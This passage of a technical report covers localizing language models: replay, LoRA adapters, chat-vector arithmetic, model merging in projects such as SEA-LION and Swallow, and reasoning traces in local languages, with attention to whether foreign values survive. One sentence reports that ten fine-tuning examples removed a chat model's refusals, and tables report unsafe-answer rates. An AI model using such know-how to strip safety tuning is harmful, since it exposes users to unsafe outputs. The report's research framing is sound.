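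How the learning rate changes during training also matters. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) describes continuing the training of an NVIDIA model with 15 billion weights for 300 billion tokens. The best schedule started at the low rate where pretraining had ended and decayed to a hundredth of that. Raising the rate first made the results worse. Introducing new question-and-answer data only in the last 50 billion tokens gave an average score of 54.3, against 53.4 when the team used it throughout. The team was improving the model's general skills on mostly familiar text, which is easier than teaching it a language, but a gradual change of data helped in both settings.

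### LoRA and other adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights $W$, it uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ stays fixed, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. In a model like Llama 2 7B, a typical $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. At rank 256, they have 12.5% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

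LoRA mainly saves memory, because training software stores several extra numbers for every weight it updates, and LoRA updates far fewer weights. It saves at most about a third of the computation, since every token still has to pass forwards and backwards through the frozen weights. A developer can keep the correction in a separate file and switch it off for English requests, which restores the base model exactly. The English answers would then lack whatever the model had learned about the country during tuning.

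*BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) added eight languages to BLOOM, an open model that covered 46, using about 200 million tokens of training text per language. It compared continued pretraining with adapters, which are small trainable parts inserted between frozen layers. Continued pretraining caused forgetting in English at every model size tested, from 560 million to 7.1 billion weights. It taught the new languages better than adapters did at the smallest size, but adapters did better above 3 billion weights.

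As in the Basque experiment, predicting text well did not guarantee good task results. After continued pretraining, the larger models predicted Russian text better than they did with adapters, but they did worse on Russian tasks. The team used no replay, and the lack of English text may partly explain why continued pretraining did worse.

A model can lose skills even when its weights are frozen, because an adapter can change how the model uses them. Yong and colleagues also used plain German text to train adapters on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions. The smallest model's median score on a three-choice German test fell from about 38.5% to 33%, the level of guessing. When the team instead trained the adapters on ordinary BLOOM and then inserted them into BLOOMZ, BLOOMZ kept its ability to follow prompts.

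### Does LoRA forget less because it learns less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) gives the standard account of how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, a model with all its weights trained scored 54.5 on tests of its old skills, and one trained with LoRA at rank 256 scored 61.7. But after mathematics training, the two methods scored almost the same (61.3 and 61.6). How much LoRA forgot depended on its rank, which suggests that much of the protection comes from limiting how far the model can change.

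In the Basque experiment, LoRA preserved most of the pattern score but gained less than a point on the Basque tasks, even at rank 512. The version with English replay did better on both, at least for that model and language.

Owodunni and Kumar's Swahili results are more favourable to LoRA. On XCOPA, a test of common sense, full training raised Llama 3.1 8B's Swahili score from 55.0 to 66.8 but cut its English score from 87 to 72 and its Spanish score from 81.4 to 57.4. LoRA in every layer raised the Swahili score almost as much, to 66.2, while English was 88 and Spanish fell much less, to 70.6. The LoRA run used rank 8, and there was no replay version to compare it with.

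Restricting LoRA to the first ten and last two layers added little, with scores of 64.6 in Swahili, 87 in English and 69.6 in Spanish. In the Llama experiments, average scores across all languages with and without this restriction differed by at most about 1.2 points on each of the four tests. The rest of the model was not entirely frozen, because the team also trained the input and output vectors, which hold about a billion weights, an eighth of the model.

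LoRA can also learn less and forget more than full training, as Marek and colleagues found when they trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematics. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on a simplified neural network that learns two tasks in turn. LoRA forgot less than full training only while the network's units had not yet specialized in the first task. Once they had specialized, LoRA reused them for the second task and forgot as much as full training. It is unclear whether a large language model is specialized in this sense.

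Some developers combine replay with limits on how far the weights move, as in Branch-and-Merge, which merges weights repeatedly during training. For premise 2, the simplest method, replaying public English, code and mathematics, has the best record. It typically adds a modest amount of computation and sometimes improves performance in the local language. Premise 2 still holds in weaker forms, for small models near their storage limit and for skills that the available substitute data doesn't cover.

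### Replay, frozen weights and values

These experiments measured skills and prediction errors, so any conclusions about values are inferences. A base model's predictions about English text cover families, religion, crime and politics as well as grammar, and replay discourages changes to all of them. Using replay to preserve English skills could therefore also preserve the base model's defaults on those topics.

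The kind of text replayed should affect how well the model keeps its original opinions. Code and mathematics express few opinions. Ordinary web pages pull the model towards their writers' views, which may resemble the base model's defaults but need not match them. *EstLLM*'s English came from Cosmopedia, which another language model wrote, so it may carry some of that model's outlook. Replaying text the model wrote itself, with a penalty for changed predictions, should preserve defaults most faithfully, because it trains the model to keep making the base model's predictions, including those that express opinions. The adaptive method might have a similar effect, because if local training changed how a model completed sentences about marriage, the method would measure a higher error on such passages and replay more of them.

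These methods would protect some defaults less than others. *Value Drifts* found that supervised fine-tuning sets many of a model's stances, and replaying web text doesn't retrain a chat model on the answers it learned at that stage. A chat-tuned model could therefore lose those stances during localization while keeping its English.

Freezing a model's weights probably protects its values less than it seems to. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the small correction it adds can change behaviour a great deal, as the BLOOMZ adapters did. Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. LoRA probably preserves the defaults that the new data doesn't touch, but a developer can still change a particular value by training on it. A developer who uses replay can also search the replayed text and remove passages that express the old value,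 which would have little downside.

A direct test would train the same base model on the same local text with several replay shares, with and without LoRA, and then ask every version the same questions about values in English and the local language. If answers in the local language moved closer to the base model's as the replay share rose, replay would be preserving the base model's defaults. Fear of capability loss could then keep foreign values in a model in a way that premise 4 leaves out. Developers would add English text to protect the model's skills and, as a side effect, preserve its values, even if they had never held back on changing those values.

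## Chat vectors and model merging

Replay and frozen weights protect a model's skills while it learns a new language. A laboratory can also restore lost skills afterwards by combining the model's weights with another model's, which requires arithmetic but no training data. This makes premise 2, that developers can't avoid the damage cheaply, harder to defend. But the other model is often the foreign developer's chat model, so merging may bring back that model's values along with the lost skills.

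### The arithmetic

The chat vector $\tau$ is the difference between the weights of a chat-tuned model and those of its pretrained version. A laboratory can add it to its localized model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\tau.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{local}}$ is the pretrained model after continued pretraining (CPT), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the addition. The table gives an example for a model with only three weights.

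| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chat | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Chat vector | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Localized | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Localized plus chat vector | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Localized plus half the chat vector | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Chat tuning did not change weight 2, so the merged model keeps the large change from localization. Localization and chat tuning moved weights 1 and 3 in opposite directions, so their merged values fall between those of the localized model and the chat model.

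The method assumes that the two changes barely interfere with each other. Let $\Delta = \theta_{\text{local}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the change from localization, and let $f$ be any score that depends smoothly on the weights. The effect of making both changes differs from the sum of their separate effects by roughly

$$\Delta^{\top} H\,\tau,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly the weights interact in producing the score. This term is small if the changes are small or affect unrelated weights. Heavy localization makes $\Delta$ larger, so a chat vector should fit a heavily localized model less well.

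Addition also requires every weight to have a counterpart, so the chat model and the localized model need the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes. They must also descend from the same pretrained model, because when two models are trained separately from random starting weights, the weight in a given position has a different function in each, even if the models have identical shapes. If localization enlarged the vocabulary, the layers that read and write tokens no longer match, and developers usually leave them out of the addition.

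### What Meta's chat vector carried

In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on Traditional Chinese, the written Chinese of Taiwan. They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text. They then either applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 80,000 examples written by GPT-4 or added Meta's chat vector, and compared the results.

GPT-4 gave the models' answers to 80 translated questions a score out of 10. GPT-3.5 judged the safety of their answers to 200 prompts per category from a Chinese test. The last column shows how often the models answered these safety prompts in Chinese.

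| How the team built the model | Chat score | Unsafe: insults | Unsafe: crime | Unsafe: discrimination | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CPT, SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2, CPT, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2, CPT, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Chat-tuned Llama 2, CPT, SFT | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 99.9% |

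The chat vector produced a better chat model than supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 examples did. On Chinese-LLaMA, another group's adaptation, fine-tuning scored higher (7.58 against 7.07). Combining the two methods worked best in both cases. The vector also beat fine-tuning on a Korean Llama 2 (6.08 against 4.15), and it worked on Breeze, a Taiwanese adaptation of a Mistral model. No people graded the answers, so small differences in these scores don't mean much.

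The English results bear on premise 2. After Chinese CPT and SFT, a 7-billion-parameter version scored only 1.64 on the English questions. With the chat vector instead of SFT, it scored 7.04, close to the 7.91 of Meta's own chat model. The fine-tuned model may have scored low partly because it answered English questions in Chinese. Even so, a laboratory could recover most of the English chat ability without writing any training examples.

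Huang and colleagues also report that the vector didn't damage the model's knowledge, but their evidence is weak. On a multiple-choice test in Chinese, all the versions they compared scored between 25.9 and 27.3, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Their evidence on longer conversations is a single dialogue in which the user asks the model to remember a "lightning bolt". The version trained from Meta's chat model forgot it, while the version with the vector remembered it, even though its fine-tuning examples contained only single exchanges.

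The safety results matter most for the survival of foreign values, because they show that the vector brought Meta's decisions about what a model should refuse into a Chinese-language model. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut unsafe answers about insults from 66% to 7.5%, far more than chance could explain. In a separate test with prompts likely to draw out toxic text, 8% of continuations were toxic after CPT, 4% after SFT and 1% with the vector in place of SFT.

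The last row of the table gives the result of training Meta's chat model directly in Chinese. That model gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of the prompts about crime, compared with 2.5% for the version that received the vector at the end. The Chinese training seems to have weakened some of Meta's safety tuning, and adding the vector afterwards avoided that loss. A merge late in development can therefore restore defaults that localization has weakened.

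These tests covered abuse, crime and discrimination, where many societies would want similar refusals. They didn't cover religion, family life or disputed territory, so it's an inference that the vector also carries Meta's opinions on those subjects. The inference is reasonable because *Value Drifts* found that SFT sets many of a model's stances, and the chat vector includes everything that SFT changed.

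### Branch-and-Merge

A laboratory can also merge copies of its own model, which doesn't bring in anyone else's chat tuning. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, call their version of this Branch-and-Merge. It divides the training data into slices and repeats three steps until it has used them all:

1. Make two copies of the current model.
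2. Train each copy on a different slice.
3. Average the weights of the two copies and start the next round from the result.

The idea is that each copy's change to the weights, $\tau_i$, consists of a useful part and some random error:

$$\tau_i = \tau^{*} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Averaging $K$ copies keeps the useful part and divides the typical size of the error by $\sqrt{K}$, so two copies shrink the error by about 29%. The merged model also stays closer to the base model. In the Bulgarian experiment with Llama 3 8B, its weights moved 66% as far as in standard training.

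The table gives average test scores. "Narrow" replay used only English web text, while "broad" replay also included Wikipedia, code and instructions with answers.

| Base model and language | Training | Replay | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Bulgarian | None | — | 44.2 | 63.9 |
| | Standard | Broad | 53.1 | 64.8 |
| | Half learning rate | Broad | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| | Branch-and-Merge | Broad | 53.4 | 66.2 |
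| Llama 3 8B, German | None | — | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| | Standard | Narrow | 53.5 | 60.8 |
| | Branch-and-Merge | Narrow | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| | Branch-and-Merge | Broad | 57.7 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Bulgarian | None | — | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| | Standard | Narrow | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| | Branch-and-Merge | Narrow | 46.2 | 54.5 |
| | Standard | Broad | 52.2 | 62.0 |
| | Branch-and-Merge | Broad | 52.1 | 63.7 |

With the same replay, Branch-and-Merge scored 1 to 3 points higher in English than standard training. Its scores in the local language were about the same or better, and it needed no extra data or computation. This is more evidence that protecting English doesn't have to come at the expense of the local language.

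The choice of replay text mattered far more than merging. For Mistral, broad replay raised the English score by more than 10 points under standard training. Some of that gain probably came from the instruction examples, which teach skills that the tests measure. Alexandrov and colleagues therefore prefer to measure forgetting by how well a model predicts unseen English text. On that measure, Branch-and-Merge did almost exactly as well as halving the learning rate, but it scored higher on the tests, by 0.8 points in Bulgarian and 1.2 in English.

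The team also used merging for instruction tuning, combining a copy of its Bulgarian Llama 3 tuned on Bulgarian examples with another tuned on English ones. The merged model scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 46.1 and 68.7 for Meta's chat model. The team matched the chat model's English without using its weights, so a laboratory can keep good English without importing a foreign developer's chat tuning. Branch-and-Merge may still preserve views that the base model learned in pretraining, because it keeps the weights closer to where they started.

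### SEA-LION's repeated merges

AI Singapore has relied much more on other companies' chat models. Ng and colleagues describe how the team finished the Llama version of SEA-LION v3 after CPT and two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. It merged the two fine-tuned versions back into the model saved after CPT.
2. It merged in Meta's original chat model, an older SEA-LION chat model and SuperNova-Lite, another company's model from the Llama 3.1 family.
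3. It ran preference training on regional data.
4. It merged the models from before and after preference training into Meta's original chat model.

Continued pretraining had also started from Meta's chat model, so Meta's chat tuning entered the project at three points. The team said it brought in outside chat models to recover the helpful, relevant and informative style of the originals. For the Gemma version, the team similarly merged in Google's chat model before preference training and another group's Gemma chat model afterwards.

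A merge can dilute what a laboratory has just taught its model. If preference training raises a weight by 0.04 and the laboratory then averages the new model with the old one, the weight ends up only 0.02 higher than before. SEA-LION v3's merges used more complicated formulas than averaging, but the last merge of the Llama version still combined the preference-trained model with two models that lacked that training.

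Ng and colleagues wanted preference training to make answers longer, more helpful and more sensitive. In the Llama version, this training also cut the regional average from 58.0 to 51.3, and the final merge raised it to 61.8. The merge undid about half of the improvement in Indonesian conversation, although Vietnamese conversation kept improving. This comes close to the behaviour in premise 4, since a team weakened its preference training to recover capability. But the loss was in regional tasks, with English almost unchanged, and the training was mainly meant to improve conversation. The team also merged the Gemma version, even though it had lost almost nothing during preference training.

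SEA-LION v4.8 also ended with a merge, so no later training adjusted any values that the merge brought in. AI Singapore combined its smaller model with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and its larger one with Nemotron 3 Super, both NVIDIA chat models. It hasn't said how much weight each model received, and it published no scores from just before the merge. Even if the merged models' values clearly matched those of NVIDIA's models, it would be hard to attribute the match to merging, because a stronger NVIDIA model had also guided the tuning.

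### Reasoning from a chat vector

Two Japanese companies have used chat vectors to give localized models the ability to reason at length before answering. Both took the vector from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 32B.

rinna's *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B* is the pretrained Qwen2.5 after a further 18 billion tokens of Japanese and English. To make rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, the company added the QwQ vector to that model and finished with preference training. *ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025) comes from a company called ABEJA, which started from Alibaba's chat-tuned Qwen2.5, continued its training in Japanese, added the QwQ vector and then trained it some more. According to Swallow LLM, the Japanese training used 100 billion tokens.

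The Swallow team compared both models with its own Qwen3 Swallow 32B, which had the highest average score. Neither of the other two had an obvious weakness, and QwQ Bakeneko did particularly well on knowledge of Japan. The team concluded that chat vectors are highly effective but aren't a general method, because they work only within one model family. It also attributed the two models' reasoning ability to the vector, not to SFT or reinforcement learning. But both companies trained their models further after adding the vector, so the scores don't measure the vector's effect alone.

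The restriction to one family also limits whose values a laboratory might import. A project that starts from Qwen2.5 can only take a vector from a model someone else built on Qwen2.5. rinna has used both QwQ and DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5. HachiML's *Reasoning Vector* offers the weight differences for that DeepSeek model as a separate download, with sample code for adding them to another model.

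A downloaded vector is also harder to check than a set of training examples. A laboratory can read its fine-tuning examples and remove those that express a view it rejects. But a vector for a 32-billion-parameter model is a list of about 32 billion numbers, and the laboratory cannot tell from reading them how they will change the model's views on marriage or politics. It has to test the merged model to find out which views the vector added along with reasoning ability.

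### Can a vector carry skills without values?

The vector's strength is the easiest thing to adjust, but adjusting it doesn't seem to separate skills from values. Huang and colleagues added Meta's vector to Chinese-LLaMA at full and half strength, with and without Chinese fine-tuning beforehand.

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Chat score | Unsafe: insults | Safety replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT, full vector | 7.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
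| CPT, half vector | 4.61 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
| CPT, SFT | 7.58 | 5.0% | 100% |
| CPT, SFT, full vector | 7.86 | 2.0% | 48.1% |
| CPT, SFT, half vector | 7.89 | 1.5% | 100% |

With the vector at full strength, the model without fine-tuning usually answered the safety prompts in English. Halving the vector fixed the language but removed much of the chat skill and most of the safe behaviour on insults. A laboratory that weakened the vector to avoid Meta's values would also have lost Meta's chat skill. The fine-tuned model needed only half the vector, but it already chatted well and rarely gave unsafe answers.

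The safe answers also appear to be tied to English. The Traditional Chinese model with the vector alone replied in Chinese to 92.5% of ordinary questions but to only 62.6% of safety prompts. An imported value might therefore show up mostly when the model switches to English, and a test that discarded English answers would miss it.

More recent work hasn't solved the problem. Owodunni and Kumar varied the strength of a vector while adding Galician and then Swahili to a model. At higher strengths, the model retained more Swahili but forgot more Galician and got worse in the languages it had learned earlier. So vectors can interfere with each other even when the aim is only to add languages. *ELO* (2026) adds a chat vector after language training and then fine-tunes on 31,000 examples, half of them in English. This method reduces the training data needed, but it isn't designed to filter out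 values.

Pruning, which discards part of a vector before adding it, is also unlikely to separate skills from values, because common methods drop weight changes either at random or by size. SEA-LION v3's developers used merging methods that allow pruning, but they kept all the changes.

Choosing a different source for the vector looks more promising. Huang and colleagues took vectors from three chat models built on Llama 2 by different developers, and the resulting Chinese models scored 7.03, 6.85 and 7.28 for chat. Chat skill doesn't seem to depend on one company's tuning. A laboratory could therefore change an English chat model's values first and then take the vector from it. Chen and colleagues may have done something similar with Thomson, whose stances they changed before CPT. If the earlier weights they later averaged back in already contained the new stances, the merge restored those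 stances.

A laboratory could even try to isolate the values. It would tune two copies, A and B, of the same pretrained model on matched examples that differ only in the values they express. Subtracting one chat vector from the other cancels the pretrained weights and should cancel most of the shared chat skill:

$$\tau_A - \tau_B = \theta_A - \theta_B.$$

Adding this difference to a localized model might change its values while leaving its skills mostly intact. If it did, that would be strong evidence against premise 3, that deep value changes need training on the scale of heavy localization.

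The evidence on national models doesn't include a test of their values before and after a merge. Ng and colleagues give scores for every stage of SEA-LION v3, but only for capabilities and conversation. The Swallow team's comparison of the Japanese reasoning models doesn't cover values either.

To fill this gap, a laboratory could fine-tune its localized model in the local language, ask it a set of questions about values, merge it with a foreign chat model (the donor), and ask again. For each question, let $v$ be the share of answers that express a particular view. The merge's effect is then

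$$s = \frac{v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}}{v_{\text{donor}} - v_{\text{before}}}.$$

An $s$ of 0 means the merge left the view unchanged, and 1 means the merged model matches the donor. Suppose 80% of the localized model's answers support a traditional view of marriage, compared with 30% of the donor's and 50% of the merged model's. Then $s$ is 0.6, so the merge moved the model 60% of the way towards the donor.

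The laboratory should repeat the test at several merge strengths and compare $s$ with the recovery in English, mathematics and coding. If skills recovered at a strength where $s$ stayed near zero, a merge could restore capability without bringing back foreign values. If $s$ always rose as skills recovered, merging to repair capability would also restore the base model's defaults. A second donor with the same skills but opposite values would show whether the answers move towards the donor or just become less stable. The laboratory should ask the questions in both the local language and English, and record which language the model replies in.

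AI Singapore could run much of this test on SEA-LION v3 if it still has the saved copies it scored at each stage. The models that rinna released in February and March 2025 allow a rougher version. They include three built on the same Japanese base, each with chat or reasoning skills from a different donor (Alibaba's ordinary chat model, QwQ or DeepSeek). If their answers on values differed in the same way as the donors' answers, the merges would be the likely cause. But preference training could also explain some of the differences, since rinna used different methods for QwQ Bakeneko and Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct.

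## Making reasoning models think in the local language

Developers localizing a reasoning model such as QwQ have to decide what language it should think in, a choice that didn't arise with earlier models. The model's thinking trace, often thousands of tokens long, is usually in English, even when the question and answer are in Thai. A Thai doctor who wants to check how the model arrived at a diagnosis therefore has to read English. Developers can make the model think in Thai, but this often makes its answers less accurate.

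Reasoning models tend to think in English largely because of their training data. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues point out in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) that most open datasets of worked reasoning contain only English. NVIDIA translated the prompts and answers in one of its datasets into five languages but left the reasoning in English.

### Forcing the language of the trace

Telling a model which language to think in often doesn't work. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. They first named the thinking language in the prompt, then also wrote the opening words of the reasoning trace in that language and let the model continue. The table shows the results with and without these opening words, averaged over all combinations of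 question language and thinking language.

| Model | Test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | AIME (competition mathematics) | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| | MGSM (school mathematics) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
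| Skywork-OR1, 32B | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Forcing the language cost the two larger models about a third of their AIME scores but made little difference in school mathematics.

The averages include unnatural combinations, such as a French question with a Telugu trace. When asked for a trace in the same language as the question, the 32B distilled model complied in about two-thirds of AIME attempts without forcing. But compliance varied widely by language. On French questions it thought in English 97% of the time. On Japanese questions it thought in Chinese 80% of the time, according to a language-detection program that can misread traces full of formulas. A localized model may therefore think in a foreign language other than English.

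In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared English reasoning traces with traces in the question's own language on 500 translated mathematics problems. They controlled the language by starting each trace with a short phrase, such as "Okay" for English. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and for QwQ-32B alone.

| Question language | Four models, English trace | Four models, local trace | QwQ-32B, English trace | QwQ-32B, local trace |
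|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| Japanese | 84.9 | 66.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 65.2 |
| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 | 67.8 | 55.6 |

The loss depended heavily on the model. The smallest, a distilled Llama with 8 billion weights, fell from 74.6 to 32.6 in Japanese. QwQ-32B lost only 2.8 points, or 14 problems, which could be due to chance. In Swahili, the models did badly even with English traces. They may have misunderstood the questions, or the machine translation may have been poor, and changing the language of the trace can't fix either.

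*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English but sometimes mistranslate the question, an error they would probably avoid by reasoning in its original language. *x1* (2026) introduces models that choose the more promising thinking language for each question. This could improve accuracy, but users still couldn't count on being able to read the trace.

### Training a model to think in many languages

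A little tuning can get a model to reason in the local language, but it doesn't restore accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B distilled model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The share of reasoning traces in the right language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and to about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on all the tests. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the loss.

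Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for staying in the right language. DeepSeek did this with R1, and Mistral with Magistral, a model with 24 billion weights. When Mofakhami and colleagues tested Magistral, it thought in the user's language 72% of the time for the languages with the most web text, but only 5% for those with the least. Mistral had trained it to do so in only six widely used languages. Mofakhami and colleagues also cite Park and others (2026), who found that reasoning traces drift towards English when training rewards only correct answers. Adding a reward for the right language reduced the drift but also lowered accuracy.

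The best recent results come from Cohere's research laboratory, where Mofakhami and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, to think in 45 languages. It has 3.35 billion weights. They started from a pretrained multilingual model and taught it three things at once:

- reasoning in English, from about 2.2 million examples
- reasoning in 44 other languages, from translated English examples, usually no more than 5,000 per language
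- answering without reasoning in 67 languages, from about 4.9 million examples marked with an instruction to respond directly.

To measure how reasoning in the user's language affects accuracy, the team also trained a twin model on the same data with all the reasoning in English. L2-Thinker reasoned in the user's language in more than 93% of cases on each of six tests. On five of them, its accuracy in languages other than English was at most about 3 points lower than the twin's. On the sixth, which tested hard mathematics, it scored 11.1 compared with the twin's 18.6, a drop of 40%.

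Forcing a model of similar size to think in the user's language hurt its performance more. When the researchers started the reasoning traces of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B in that language, its score on the hard mathematics fell from 39.8 to 27.6, and its score for open-ended writing fell from 79.9 to 67.7. L2-Thinker did as well as its twin on open-ended writing. Qwen still solved more of the hard problems than L2-Thinker, which the researchers attribute to reinforcement learning that L2-Thinker lacked.

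Reasoning examples in one language also helped with others. Models trained to reason in English and one other language were tested on school mathematics questions in languages for which they had seen no reasoning examples. They thought in the user's language on only 14% of these questions, while a model trained on ten other languages did so on 60%. A country with few reasoning examples in its own language could therefore benefit from examples in its neighbours' languages.

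The order of training mattered too. When the team taught other languages to a model already trained to reason in English, it thought in the right language but lost accuracy. Merging separately trained models preserved accuracy, but the merged model thought entirely in English. A laboratory that localizes a finished reasoning model has to teach the language after the reasoning, which is the less favourable order, unless the original developer has also released the pretrained version.

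### How Swallow's models stopped reasoning

The Swallow team had a more basic problem, because ordinary continued pretraining (CPT) tends to stop a reasoning model from reasoning at all. Okazaki reports that this greatly lowers the performance of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Web pages rarely show the reasoning behind their conclusions, so training on billions of tokens of them presumably teaches a model to state conclusions directly.

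The team first left worked reasoning out of CPT and introduced it during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In 10 to 40% of their attempts at AIME problems, the resulting models repeated the same thoughts endlessly and never answered. Mixing worked reasoning into CPT reduced these failures, and the models remained stable after SFT. The examples were fairly cheap to produce because gpt-oss-120b could write them. Okazaki also considers this approach easier to manage than stabilizing the reasoning through reinforcement learning, which can lower performance.

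Another of the team's experiments shows how easily SFT can switch off reasoning in one language. The team trained a base model on English science, mathematics and coding examples with worked reasoning, then tried adding Japanese conversations with the reasoning removed.

| Test | Base model | English reasoning | English reasoning and Japanese conversations without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese GPQA | 37.5 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
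| Japanese mathematics | 75.8 | 85.9 | 68.6 |
| Japanese coding | 70.7 | 80.1 | 69.3 |
| English GPQA | 40.4 | 47.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME | 15.0 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| English coding | 1.3 | 29.6 | 37.7 |

English examples alone raised every score, so the reasoning the model learned in English transferred to Japanese. Adding the Japanese conversations undid the Japanese gains, while the English scores kept rising. The changes in Japanese GPQA are small enough to be due to chance, but all three Japanese tests moved the same way.

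Okazaki explains that the model had learned not to reason when asked a question in Japanese. It could still reason, and did so better than before in English. An English regression test would therefore have shown only improvement, even though the model had got worse in the language the project was meant to serve. Swallow LLM describes a similar fault in the first version of Qwen3 Swallow, which the team never released. That version failed to reason deeply in response to Japanese prompts and sometimes didn't finish its reasoning traces.

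The Cohere results seem to contradict this, because examples without reasoning helped L2-Thinker. When Mofakhami and colleagues raised the share of such examples from zero to 10%, the share of school mathematics questions on which the model thought in the user's language rose from 46% to 89%, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. These figures are for languages in which its training data contained no worked reasoning.

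The difference probably comes from how the two teams presented the examples. The Cohere team marked them with an instruction to answer directly, and its mix also contained worked reasoning in several languages. In the Swallow experiment, Japanese appeared only in examples without reasoning, so the model could learn to skip reasoning whenever it saw Japanese. Even with the instruction, the Cohere model began to skip its reasoning when the marked examples made up around 40% of the data.

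Other laboratories could easily make the same mistake. They may have spent years collecting chat data in their own language for older models, and that data contains no reasoning. Adding it unchanged to a reasoning model's training data could make the model worse in that language.

The Swallow team restored reasoning without making its models think in Japanese. Its training examples pair Japanese questions with English reasoning traces, in ordinary conversations as well as in science and mathematics. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct answers, so it didn't encourage Japanese traces either. The released models' good Japanese scores therefore don't show that they can reason in Japanese.

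### Weak reasoning, lost habits and long traces

A reasoning model can do badly in a local language because it reasons poorly in that language, because it no longer reliably reasons before answering, or because its reasoning traces are too long. These causes need different remedies, so a laboratory should test for each.

The laboratory can detect weak reasoning in the local language by asking the same local-language questions but having the model write its reasoning trace in English. If accuracy rises, the model probably understands the questions but reasons about them less well in the local language. The base model needs the same test, because the weakness may predate localization. Qi, Tam and their colleagues tested models that nobody had localized, so the losses they found weren't caused by forgetting and don't support premise 1, that localization damages existing skills.

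If a model has lost the habit of reasoning, its traces are missing, empty or unfinished. The laboratory should count these separately for each language, since a model can reason normally in English and skip reasoning in Japanese. It should also check the format of the traces. Swallow LLM found that the Japanese model ELYZA-Thinking sometimes marked the end of its trace more than once. The scoring program couldn't handle this, which may have made the model look worse at coding than it was.

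Tests and services limit how many tokens a model can write, so a long trace can use up the limit before the model answers. For example, a Khmer trace of 8,000 tokens under the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer would take about 40,000 under Nemotron's, which would exceed a limit of 32,000. Raising the limit for Khmer would show how much of a low score comes from running out of tokens.

A model that repeats itself can also run out of space, and a higher limit won't help it. Mofakhami and colleagues measured repetition by looking at every sequence of four tokens in a trace:

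$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}.$$

When forced to think in the user's language, Qwen3.5 4B had a repetition score above 0.6 on a test of following instructions. A passage scores 0.6 if it has 1,000 sequences but only 400 different ones. The model's reasoning traces also grew longer in languages with less web text. L2-Thinker repeated itself much less and used fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on average, partly because its tokenizer suits many languages.

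### Does an English trace bring English-language values?

If a developer keeps the reasoning trace in English to protect accuracy, the model may reason about marriage or filial duty in English before answering in Thai. English-language values could then influence the Thai answer, even if the developer tuned the model on Thai examples.

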